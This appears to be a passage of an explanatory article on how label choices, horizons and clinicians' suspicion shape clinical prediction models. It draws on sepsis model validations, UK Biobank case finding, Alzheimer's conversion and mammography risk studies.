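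The dataset should then include everyone eligible at that moment, whatever happened to them afterwards, so the selection criteria cannot depend on the future. Lauritsen and colleagues excluded admissions shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, and acknowledged that a hospital could not apply this rule to current patients because their length of stay is not yet known. Patients can also remain eligible after the obvious period of risk ends. The tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* notes that patients often count as at risk of a catheter infection for 48 hours after the catheter is removed, by which time they may be on another ward.

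People who are already in the target state need to be excluded or analysed separately. In the sepsis example, a patient who is already septic by hour 12 needs detection rather than a forecast, and including that patient would make the forecasts look better than they are. Reps and colleagues excluded anyone with an earlier record of dementia. This exclusion doesn't remove people with undiagnosed dementia, whose recent symptoms and tests may reveal it. Where this is a concern, Reps and colleagues suggest leaving a gap, for example by predicting diagnoses made between 60 and 365 days after the observation. The gap won't remove every hidden case, since some people go undiagnosed for longer.

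If a forecast has to be updated as new data arrive, the training data should also contain repeated observations. Sherman and colleagues trained one model on a single observation 12 hours after admission and another on observations throughout the stay. When both models predicted death repeatedly, the first had an AUROC of 0.821 and the second 0.882. Patients with long stays supplied more of the second model's training examples, and drawing six examples at random for each patient raised its AUROC to 0.900. The same reasoning applies to conversations, where training only on the last comment before a fight would be another way of counting back from the outcome.

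When a researcher has only case-control data, Yuan and colleagues suggest observing each case at a random length of time from the event, over a period long enough to cover the whole transition from health to disease. They illustrate the need for a long enough period with the London cholera outbreak of 1854. Henry Whitehead, a clergyman, asked who had drunk from the Broad Street pump, looking back between one and ten days from each death. This was long enough because cholera develops within five days of infection. Typhoid can take 30 days, so if the disease had been typhoid, the same questions would have missed many of the drinks that caused it.

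### Setting the horizon

Once the observation time t is fixed, the label needs a horizon H. The usual horizon label is:

Y = 1 if the event occurs at any time after t and no later than t + H, and Y = 0 if it does not

A horizon label records whether the event will occur within the next H, rather than exactly H from now. Lauritsen and colleagues' backward model learned only from septic patients who were exactly 12 hours from onset. A 12-hour horizon label would also count a patient five hours from onset as positive, and a doctor would want to know about that patient.

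The horizon should fit the decision the forecast is meant to inform, for example by allowing enough time for a preventive treatment to work. Whether a forecast that far ahead is possible then depends on the data. In the invented heart-attack example, a test on 1 January finds all 30 people who will have an attack within three months, but only a quarter of the 120 who will have one within a year.

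Positive labels become rare when the horizon is short and predictions are frequent. When Lauritsen and colleagues made a prediction every six hours with a 12-hour horizon, they had one positive example for every 750 negative ones. AUROC doesn't reflect this imbalance, but staff would notice it through false alarms.

Hospital records often have gaps, so the absence of a recorded event doesn't prove that the patient was well. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, use a three-part rule for organ failure in intensive care:

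- The label is positive if the record shows failure at any time within the horizon.
- The label is negative if the record shows no failure and confirms at least once within the horizon that the patient was stable.
- If the record confirms neither failure nor stability, there is no label, and that time point is left out of both training and testing.

Burger and colleagues set the horizon at 8 hours for circulatory failure, 24 hours for respiratory failure and 48 hours for kidney failure.

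The rule avoids treating missing data as a good outcome, but one stable reading is weak evidence over a long horizon. A patient confirmed stable after two hours, with no later data, would get a negative label for the full 48 hours. The retina study by Bora and colleagues more strictly required a clear examination near or after the end of the two-year horizon, but requiring evidence that late loses more patients to censoring. Used alone, the rule also gives a positive label to a patient who is already in failure at t and remains so, which is why the earlier step of separating such patients matters.

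Sherman and colleagues handled gaps differently in the potassium task, using the most recent earlier result as the label when there was no test result at the target time. This keeps every time point, but the earlier result may date from before the prediction and may already be among the model's inputs. In those cases the label is a snapshot again, and some of the forward model's 0.829 may come from reproducing a value that was already known.

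## Clinical labels that record what doctors already suspect

A potassium result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Doctors order many tests, and write most diagnoses, because something about a patient worries them. Hospital records therefore reflect what doctors suspected as well as how ill the patient was. Even with a sensible observation time and horizon, a model trained on these records can end up mostly predicting what doctors already suspected.

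### How suspicion enters the record

Suppose a nurse notices at 2:00 p.m. that a patient is confused. A doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, a sign that organs may be short of oxygen, at 2:15, and starts antibiotics at 3:00. At 5:00, laboratory results show that the patient's kidneys are failing. The patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis, so the dataset records 5:00 as the time of onset. A model that raises an alert at 3:30 therefore has a lead time, the interval between alert and event, of 90 minutes, even though the doctor began treatment half an hour before the alert.

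The orders at 2:15 are among the model's inputs. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a clinician's decision to order an unusual test from the test's result, which describes the patient's body. The decision alone can be very informative. The paper cites a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count had better three-year survival, on average, than patients whose count was normal but was tested at an unusual time, such as the middle of the night.

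*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) is named after the problem this creates in early-warning models. In the paper's own training data, from an emergency department, doctors had ordered a lactate test for 99% of the patients with sepsis and 49% of the others. The paper criticises a sepsis model by Delahanty and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, that replaced every missing test result with −9,999. Because low lactate is healthy, this gave an impossibly good result to anyone whose doctor had not ordered the test.

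Prasad and colleagues warn that this could lead to an "awareness deadlock". A doctor who doesn't suspect sepsis orders no tests, the model gives a low score because there are no results, and the low score reassures the doctor. They present this as a theoretical risk and report no case of it, but it would affect the patients a warning would help most.

The label also depends on a doctor's suspicion, since common definitions of sepsis require a culture and antibiotics, both of which a doctor has to order. If antibiotic orders are also an input, the model is partly predicting an event from itself, a fault called incorporation bias. Removing the orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that worried staff may also take more physiological measurements.

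### The first Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells the record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Clinicians miss some cases, and Karandeep Singh, who later helped test the model, said that Epic had in effect trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

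Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer than Epic's to those of Medicare and the CDC. Singh attributed the gap to this difference and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But the hospitals were different too, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the gap came from the label.

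Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only which of the model's scores they counted. For 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, they took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off. One cut-off was the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria. A stricter one also excluded scores after the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They used this order as a recognition proxy, a recorded act that researchers take as the time when clinicians suspected the condition. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the order came before the patient met the criteria.

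| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and any recognition proxy | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing, so the model gave these doctors no useful warning before they acted. Its performance depended most on blood cultures, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. The AUROC was 0.53 with a cut-off at the first culture order alone, and 0.61, almost the same as without any proxy, with a cut-off at the first order for fluids.

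Reliance on the doctors' actions doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information about the patient. The median septic patient had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when the criteria were met, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so earlier and sparser data may account for more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC. The scoring method may also have contributed, because a patient whose record stops early has fewer chances to reach a high score.

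*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for this first version. The hospital, the definition of sepsis and the cut-off all affect the result.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital system can tune it on its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They defined cases by Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines organ dysfunction with suspected infection. They used the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis.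 The lead times are medians for the cases the model caught, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of all cases.

| Health system | AUROC before Sepsis-3 | AUROC before recognition | Lead time before Sepsis-3 | Lead time before recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
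| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version is a real improvement over the old one. The old version ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC before Sepsis-3 was between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new version's at every site, so the new definition of sepsis can't explain the difference. The new version also did better before clinicians recognized sepsis. In Oregon, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 while two-thirds of the warning time disappeared, so lead time needs to be measured separately.

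False alarms remain common, since 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at the same threshold. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. On Epic's advice, the study didn't use scores from that period.

A more basic limit is that the Sepsis-3 label requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis but nobody cultures or treats them, they count as a non-case, and an alert for them counts as a false alarm. The study can therefore show that the model often alerts before doctors act, but not whether it detects sepsis that doctors miss altogether. The alerts were also live, so they could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after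 the new version was introduced, which is some evidence against a large effect.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system and compared three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | What sets the onset time | Cases | AUROC |
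|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 and not at all for the other two definitions. They contrasted this with Kamran and colleagues' result and concluded that performance before clinical recognition had not significantly degraded. The test is weak for Sepsis-3 because a culture or antibiotics already sets the onset time, so the cut-off excludes very few scores. It is more informative for SEP-1 because that onset time doesn't depend on a doctor's order.

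A cut-off at the first lactate order reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That area usually rises when cases make up a larger share of the patients, so the two AUROCs may have been measured on different groups of patients. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, a cut-off at the lactate order lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

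Even a warning that comes before Sepsis-3 onset may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. That figure may be too high, because clinicians are probably more alert to sepsis when reading a prepared vignette than when working on a busy ward. Still, the median lead time in Dutta and colleagues' study was only 3.4 hours at a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, so many such alerts could come after an attentive doctor would have begun treatment.

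### Predicting with and without care activity

The sepsis studies remove care activity from the record and measure how much performance drops. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues instead kept care activity and almost nothing else. For 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals, they gave their models basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the items the hospital billed for on the first day, such as a chest X-ray or a dose of aspirin. The models had no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. They compared these models with published ones that used full electronic records.

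| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The labels here are actual later outcomes, so using a label from the future does not prevent a model from relying on doctors' judgement. The models that used charges were also at a disadvantage because their data stopped at midnight. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges, while the published models had a full 24 hours of data.

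Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with similar performance may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model meant to guide individual decisions should beat these figures. The benchmark is sensible, but the comparison doesn't prove that full-record models work this way, because the two sets of models used data from different hospitals and patients. A charge can also reflect illness as well as suspicion, since a patient who can't breathe will be billed for oxygen whatever the doctor suspects.

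Prasad and colleagues tested how well a model can predict sepsis before doctors suspect it. Their simplest model used only age, sex and the vital signs that staff record for nearly everyone on arrival in the emergency department. Its AUROC was 0.77 on held-out patients. Adding three yes-or-no questions and whether the patient had a major long-term illness raised it to 0.83. At four hospitals in later years, the simplest model scored 0.74 to 0.79 and the second scored 0.78 to 0.83. Researchers answered the questions from old notes, so the second model still needs a trial with triage staff. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the simplest model might best be used to prompt a doctor to consider a lactate test, which could lead to testing before the doctor suspects sepsis.

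### Tests that no doctor chose to order

To find out what medical records omit, researchers need test results from people no doctor had chosen to test. UK Biobank, a large research study, has them because it took blood from its volunteers when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these results with the medical records of 186,449 participants, checking whether people with blood values in the range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia already had a diagnosis or relevant treatment on record.

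| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a value in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share with no record at enrolment | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of those who got a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

A missing record is not always a mistake, because one blood test doesn't establish a diagnosis and a doctor may decide that a borderline value needs no label. In line with this, 23% of people with very mild unrecorded anaemia had a record within five years, compared with 54% of those with the most severe, though that still left nearly half of the severe group without one. Doctors had often seen an abnormal result themselves. Among people with kidney values in the disease range who never got a record, 70% of those with usable data had a later abnormal result from their own general practice.

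Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a recorded diagnosis to test, a task called case finding. All the models used the same inputs, which came from records before enrolment and excluded the enrolment blood results. One model learned from recorded diagnoses, as most models built on medical records do. Another learned from the blood values of people without a recorded diagnosis. Each selected the 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis who had the highest scores. The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with diabetes-range values, 23% fewer with kidney disease and 29% fewer with anaemia than the model trained on blood values. For anaemia, it needed 15 tests to find each case, compared with 11 for the other model and 33 for random testing.

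Part of that gap arises because the two models learned from different groups of people. A fairer test of the label alone keeps the training population the same and adds everyone with a disease-range value to the recorded cases. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on this combined label. The result also depends somewhat on the type of model. Logistic regression showed no gap for kidney disease until the researchers removed several hundred sparse inputs that had made the model trained on blood values fit badly.

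A small calculation shows how recorded diagnoses mislead a model. Let g be the chance that a person has a record of the condition, and c the chance that someone with the condition has a record of it. The chance of having the condition, recorded or not, is then g/c. Among people without a record, the chance of having the condition is:

P(condition | no record) = (g/c − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a diagnosis. People in the first group see doctors often, so 90% of those with the condition have a record of it, compared with only 50% in the second group. The formula gives a 1.2% chance of an undiagnosed condition in the first group and 11.1% in the second. A model trained on recorded diagnoses gives both groups a score of 10%, although undiagnosed cases are nine times as common in the second.

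Some methods correct for missing diagnoses by assuming that everyone with a condition is equally likely to have it recorded. That assumption didn't hold in UK Biobank. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those whose general practice had tested them in the previous year had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 39% of the rest. Some of this difference arises because doctors regularly test people they have already diagnosed. Contrary to what one might expect, unrecorded anaemia was more likely to be diagnosed within five years in the most deprived participants than in the least deprived, and in non-white participants than in white ones. Its severity didn't explain either difference.

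When Jeong and colleagues estimated c for each person and applied the formula, the corrected models found more cases of kidney disease and anaemia. Training directly on blood values usually did as well or better. Both approaches need independent measurements for at least some people.

The choice of label changed who would be offered a test. For diabetes, the model trained on blood values selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis and found 89% of the cases among them. The model trained on diagnoses selected 26% and found 32%. Among white participants, the two models found the same share of cases. But only about 3% of the non-white participants selected had a diabetes-range value. Part of the group's higher rate may reflect the test, which can read higher in South Asian and Black people at the same level of blood sugar.

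### New diagnoses of old conditions

Using later diagnoses as labels may not avoid the problem, because a condition can be present before it is diagnosed. Jeong and colleagues found that 866 participants received their first recorded diabetes diagnosis in the year after enrolment, and 48% of them were already in the diabetes range when they enrolled.

The share is so high because undiagnosed cases had built up before enrolment. Of the 1,245 people with an unrecorded diabetes-range value, about 416 (one in three) received a diagnosis within a year. The other 450 or so diagnoses came from roughly 164,000 people below the range, or about one in 360. As doctors diagnosed the existing cases, their share of new diagnoses fell to 29% in the second year and 13% in years two to five. About half of the positive labels for "diabetes diagnosed within one year" therefore record the detection of existing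 cases. The 60-day gap that Reps and colleagues suggested for excluding hidden cases would leave many of them in the data.

For anaemia, the best label for one purpose was the worst for the other. The table gives AUROCs among people with no record at enrolment. The models differ only in their training labels and the people those labels cover.

| Training label | Anaemia at enrolment | Diagnosis within five years |
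|---|---|---|
| Blood value at enrolment | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Existing record or blood value | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Existing record | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Diagnosis within five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

The two targets mostly concern different people. Only 31% of those with unrecorded anaemia at enrolment received a diagnosis within five years, and about 85% of all the people diagnosed in that period had normal haemoglobin when they enrolled. There is therefore little reason to expect a model that learns to predict diagnoses to be good at finding existing anaemia. For diabetes, where most existing cases soon received a diagnosis, the model trained on five-year diagnoses found existing cases about as well as the model trained on blood values.

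Jeong and colleagues conclude that developers should test a case-finding model against the condition itself rather than later diagnoses. That is right for finding people who are ill now. Forecasting anaemia would still require a label from a later date, because blood values at enrolment gave the worst predictions of later diagnoses. Anaemia also often passes. Among 452 people whose anaemia was still unrecorded when UK Biobank measured them again a few years later, only 26% were still in the anaemic range. But a later diagnosis is an imperfect label for a forecast, because it depends on whether anyone tests the person and records the result. The best label would be a second blood test, given to everyone at the end of the forecast period.

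### When doctors' judgement is useful

If doctors already suspect that a patient is ill, a model can legitimately use what they have done. Yang and colleagues distinguish prediction before doctors have formed a judgement from sorting patients by risk after the first investigations, and say that each needs its own evaluation. Suppose twenty patients on a ward are waiting for culture results and intensive care has two free beds. The doctors already know that these patients might have sepsis, but a ranking of who is most likely to get worse could help them decide who gets the beds. Their orders may reflect experienced judgement that appears nowhere else in the data.

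Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest other uses, such as planning staffing based on how all current patients are likely to progress. A model based on care activity could also be compared with one based on scans. If the doctors' actions imply low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the doctors have overlooked something or the scan model is wrong.

A high overall AUROC is poor evidence for the first of these uses. Much of it may come from separating suspected patients from everyone else, using signals such as a culture order, which can't distinguish between patients who all have one. In Dutta and colleagues' study, patients went home from the emergency department after about two-thirds of visits. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through that department. A model for patients under suspicion should be tested on such patients, and may need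 to be trained on them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues found that a model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than one trained on all admissions.

Doctors also need to know that the score partly reflects their own actions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model's risk score may still be high because the doctor ordered the test. The doctor could mistake this for independent evidence and order more tests to find out what the model has detected.

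## Using disease detectors to predict later disease

Epic's first sepsis model gave little warning before doctors acted, partly because it flagged cases they already suspected. Some researchers deliberately use a detector to forecast disease, much as health agencies do with the diabetes questionnaire. Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer are good tests of this shortcut, because both often develop over years and researchers have scans taken before diagnosis.

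### From mild cognitive impairment to dementia

People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have memory or thinking problems that are worse than normal for their age but don't interfere much with daily life. Some go on to develop dementia, a change researchers call conversion. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* (Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most commonly reported conversion rate as 10% to 15% a year. Other people with MCI stay at the same level for years, and some return to normal.

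To train a model on conversion itself, researchers have to follow people with MCI until enough of them convert. An older practice avoids the wait by training on scans of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. The model then predicts conversion for anyone with MCI whose scan looks more like the patients' scans than the healthy people's.

Khan, Westman and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Hippocampal Subfield Measures as Predictors of Conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment*, built a classifier from the volumes of subfields of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. It put 82% of 291 Alzheimer's patients and 331 healthy people in the correct group. They then applied it to 447 people with mild cognitive impairment, of whom 90 converted to Alzheimer's within a year. The classifier flagged 73 of the 90 converters (81.1%), but also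 183 of the 357 people who stayed stable (51.3%). A version that used only one subfield, the presubiculum, flagged the same number of converters and 51.0% of the stable group.

The scores had some predictive value. The full classifier flagged 256 people, and 29% of them converted within the year, compared with 9% of the other 191. But a doctor who treated the flag as a forecast for the coming year would have been wrong about roughly seven in ten of the people flagged.

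The average volumes of the left presubiculum suggest why. They were 309 cubic millimetres in Alzheimer's patients, 324 in converters, 363 in stable MCI and 410 in healthy people. The midpoint between patients and healthy people is about 359, close to the stable group's average, so a cut-off near the midpoint splits that group roughly in half. It is suitable for detecting Alzheimer's but not for predicting who will convert within a year. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more converters.

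Khan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to stable patients who will convert later. That is plausible for some of the false alarms, but one year of follow-up can't show how many.

Aguilar, Muehlboeck and colleagues (2014), in *Application of a MRI based index to longitudinal atrophy change*, scanned people twice, a year apart. Their index, built from 57 brain measurements, was close to 1 for Alzheimer's patients and close to 0 for healthy people, with a cut-off at 0.5. The study included 73 people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), 13 of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's by the second scan. Using the first scan, the index flagged 11 of those 13 and 21 of the other 60. Using the second, it flagged 12 of the 13 and 32 of the 60. Average scores rose between the scans in every group, including healthy people.

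These percentages are rough because there were only 13 converters. The participants also came from one of the two cohorts that Khan and colleagues used. More tellingly, neither a person's index at the start nor its change over the year predicted how fast their thinking would decline. The index measured how far the brain had shrunk, which is useful for finding people close to a diagnosis but not for estimating their rate of decline.

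### Better detectors and better labels

Improving the detector can improve the forecast. In *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, Wang, Erus and colleagues (2024) trained models to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in one group, such as the over-80s. They adapted each model to another group by adding 10% of that group's data to the training set. Then they tested whether the models could tell people with mild cognitive impairment who progressed to Alzheimer's within three years from those who stayed stable. For a model trained on over-80s and applied to people under 65, adaptation raised the AUROC on this test from 0.73 to 0.80. For some other pairs of groups, adaptation made no difference.

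Very little of this training used later outcomes. The researchers used 20% of the MCI cases to turn the detector's score into a classification. Because the score was the only input, this step could move the cut-off or reverse the whole ranking, but it couldn't otherwise reorder people. The detector's labels also contained some information about the future, because Wang, Erus and colleagues kept only healthy people who remained healthy at later visits and patients whose diagnosis didn't change. This removed some people with early, unrecognised disease from the healthy group, which may have made the detector better at forecasting.

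Training on conversion itself should be better still, but the published evidence is too weak to show by how much. Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that predicted conversion at least two years ahead. Seven of the models were disease detectors, and the five with a reported AUROC scored between 0.61 and 0.87. The studies that developed models without testing them on a separate cohort, nearly all of which trained on people with MCI, reported 0.71 to 0.98. When researchers tested MCI-trained models on other cohorts, most results were between 0.73 and 0.87, which is not clearly better than the detectors. This comparison favours the detectors, because all seven were trained and tested within the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study, and none was tested on another cohort.

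The reviewers rated all 62 studies at high risk of bias. Most had too few converters for the number of measurements they tried, and only nine reported checking calibration. The data were also narrow, since 55 studies used ADNI, where 87% of participants are white and 85% have higher education.

Another fault is that a label for future disease can partly reflect the patient's present state. Many models used the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking, as an input, and the diagnosis of Alzheimer's depended partly on the same test. Several studies required a score between 20 and 26 for the diagnosis. Someone who scores 27 at the first visit needs to lose only one point to fall in that range, so a model can do well by finding the people who are already closest to it.

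### Detection and risk models in mammography

Breast screening programmes regularly take X-rays, called mammograms, of women without symptoms. A detection model estimates whether a mammogram shows cancer. A risk model estimates the chance that a woman who seems healthy will be diagnosed with breast cancer in the coming years, so that a clinic can offer extra scans to those at highest risk. Up to a third of breast cancers in Europe are interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. They are a natural target for risk models.

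The best-known risk model is Mirai. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, its developers trained it on 210,819 screening examinations from a Boston hospital, and it estimates the risk for each of the next five years. The label is a future diagnosis, but some of the positive examples show a tumour that is already there, because the training data include examinations at which radiologists found a cancer.

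*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested two detection models and two risk models on 20,187 Swedish screening examinations. One of the four, RSNA Detection, won a 2023 competition, and the two Transpara models are commercial products. Of the examinations, 741 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within two years. Screening found 524 of these cancers, and the other 217 were interval cancers. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

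| Cancers to identify | RSNA Detection | Transpara Detection | Mirai Risk | Transpara Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the screen or within two years | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Interval cancers only | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Found after a later screening round, up to seven years on | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Transpara Detection matched Mirai for interval cancers, although only Mirai was designed to predict risk. The two performed about equally even for cancers found up to seven years later.

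Transpara Risk did better on both tasks. Its developers trained it only on examinations that radiologists had judged negative, so it could not learn from cancers they had already found. It combines a score for breast texture, which the developers designed to be independent of visible lesions, with breast density and the score from Transpara Detection, so the best forecaster in the comparison includes a detector. The study can't show how much of Transpara Risk's advantage comes from the extra inputs and how much from the training examples.

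Both Transpara models have an AUROC of 0.92 in the top row, but when the researchers set them to find as many cancers as the radiologists had, the risk model raised about twice as many false alarms as the detection model (1,176 against 567). The risk model found more of the interval cancers (84 against 54) and correspondingly fewer of those visible at the screen.

For the interval cancers, the researchers also set each model to flag 10% of the cancer-free examinations. At that setting, Transpara Risk flagged 108 of the 217 cancers and Transpara Detection flagged 89. The models overlapped on 84 cancers, so a clinic that already used the detector would catch 24 more by adding the risk model. Both models missed 104 cancers, nearly half of the total.

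These figures come from one manufacturer's machines and one population. In the first two rows of the table, a mammogram counts as cancer-free if the woman's cancer appeared more than two years later, which penalises a model for recognising long-term risk.

### Lesions that are already visible

Suppose a woman has a screening mammogram in March that shows a small, unclear shadow. The radiologist judges it harmless, and in November she finds a lump. Her March examination counts as an interval cancer, and a detector may give it a high score because the tumour was already there. That score correctly predicts her diagnosis, but it reflects the chance that she already has cancer, not the chance that a healthy woman will develop it. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues suggest that many of the 84 cancers flagged by both models already showed signs of a lesion.

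If early tumours supply much of the signal, performance should fall as the horizon gets longer. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) tested Mirai on screening mammograms from Atlanta. Mirai's AUROC was 0.84 for cancers within one year, 0.74 within two, and 0.71 within five. The longer horizons include the cancers from earlier years, so the AUROC for cancers that appeared only in the fifth year is probably lower than 0.71. The researchers call the one-year figure a debatable measure of risk prediction, because the cancer may already exist when the mammogram is taken.

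*Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports a similar but less regular decline for another model, from 0.90 at one year to 0.78 at four, followed by a rise to 0.81 at five.

An earlier test of Mirai on the Atlanta data had also included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors usually order because of a symptom or a suspicious screen. When Donnelly and colleagues removed them, the five-year AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Including images that doctors ordered because they already suspected disease can therefore inflate an imaging model's results too.

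In *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting*, Santeramo, Damiani and colleagues (2024) ran Mirai and three detection models on mammograms of 3,386 women, taken three years apart. Radiologists had found nothing on the earlier mammograms. Half of the women had a cancer found at the later date, during an English screening visit, and the other half were matched women without cancer.

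| Model | Built for | AUROC at diagnosis | AUROC three years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Risk | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GMIC | Detection | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| NY-H | Detection | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| NY | Detection | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Santeramo and colleagues conclude that better detectors are likely to be better risk predictors. Four models are a small sample for that claim, and one pair counts against it. NY-H was much better than NY at detecting disease but no better at predicting it three years ahead.

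Their results by tumour size are stronger evidence. For cancers that measured at least 30 millimetres at diagnosis, the models' AUROCs three years earlier were 0.64 to 0.74. For those under 10 millimetres, the three detectors scored 0.54 to 0.56, little better than guessing, while Mirai scored 0.64. The researchers attribute this to large tumours being more likely to have been present at the earlier screen. For the fastest-growing cancers, called grade 3, they found very little connection between the models' performance at the two dates.

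### What Mirai relies on

Mirai needs images of both breasts. When Donnelly and colleagues had images of only one, they used its mirror image for the other, and Mirai predicted low risk every time. When they did the same with images from complete examinations, Mirai still predicted low risk, even for breasts with lesions that needed attention. Traits such as inherited density tend to affect both breasts, so this result suggests that Mirai depends heavily on local changes in one breast.

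AsymMirai, a model built to test the idea, scores only the differences between matching areas of the left and right breast. Its five-year AUROC was 0.66, compared with Mirai's 0.71. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.7, so differences between the breasts explain roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

*Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai* (2025) traced the signal to particular kinds of lesion. It examined 512 features that Mirai computes from an image and picked out 18 that respond to calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Among women with no cancer in the first six months, a model using only those 18 features had a five-year AUROC of 0.66, the same as the full Mirai. A model using 18 features for masses scored 0.57.

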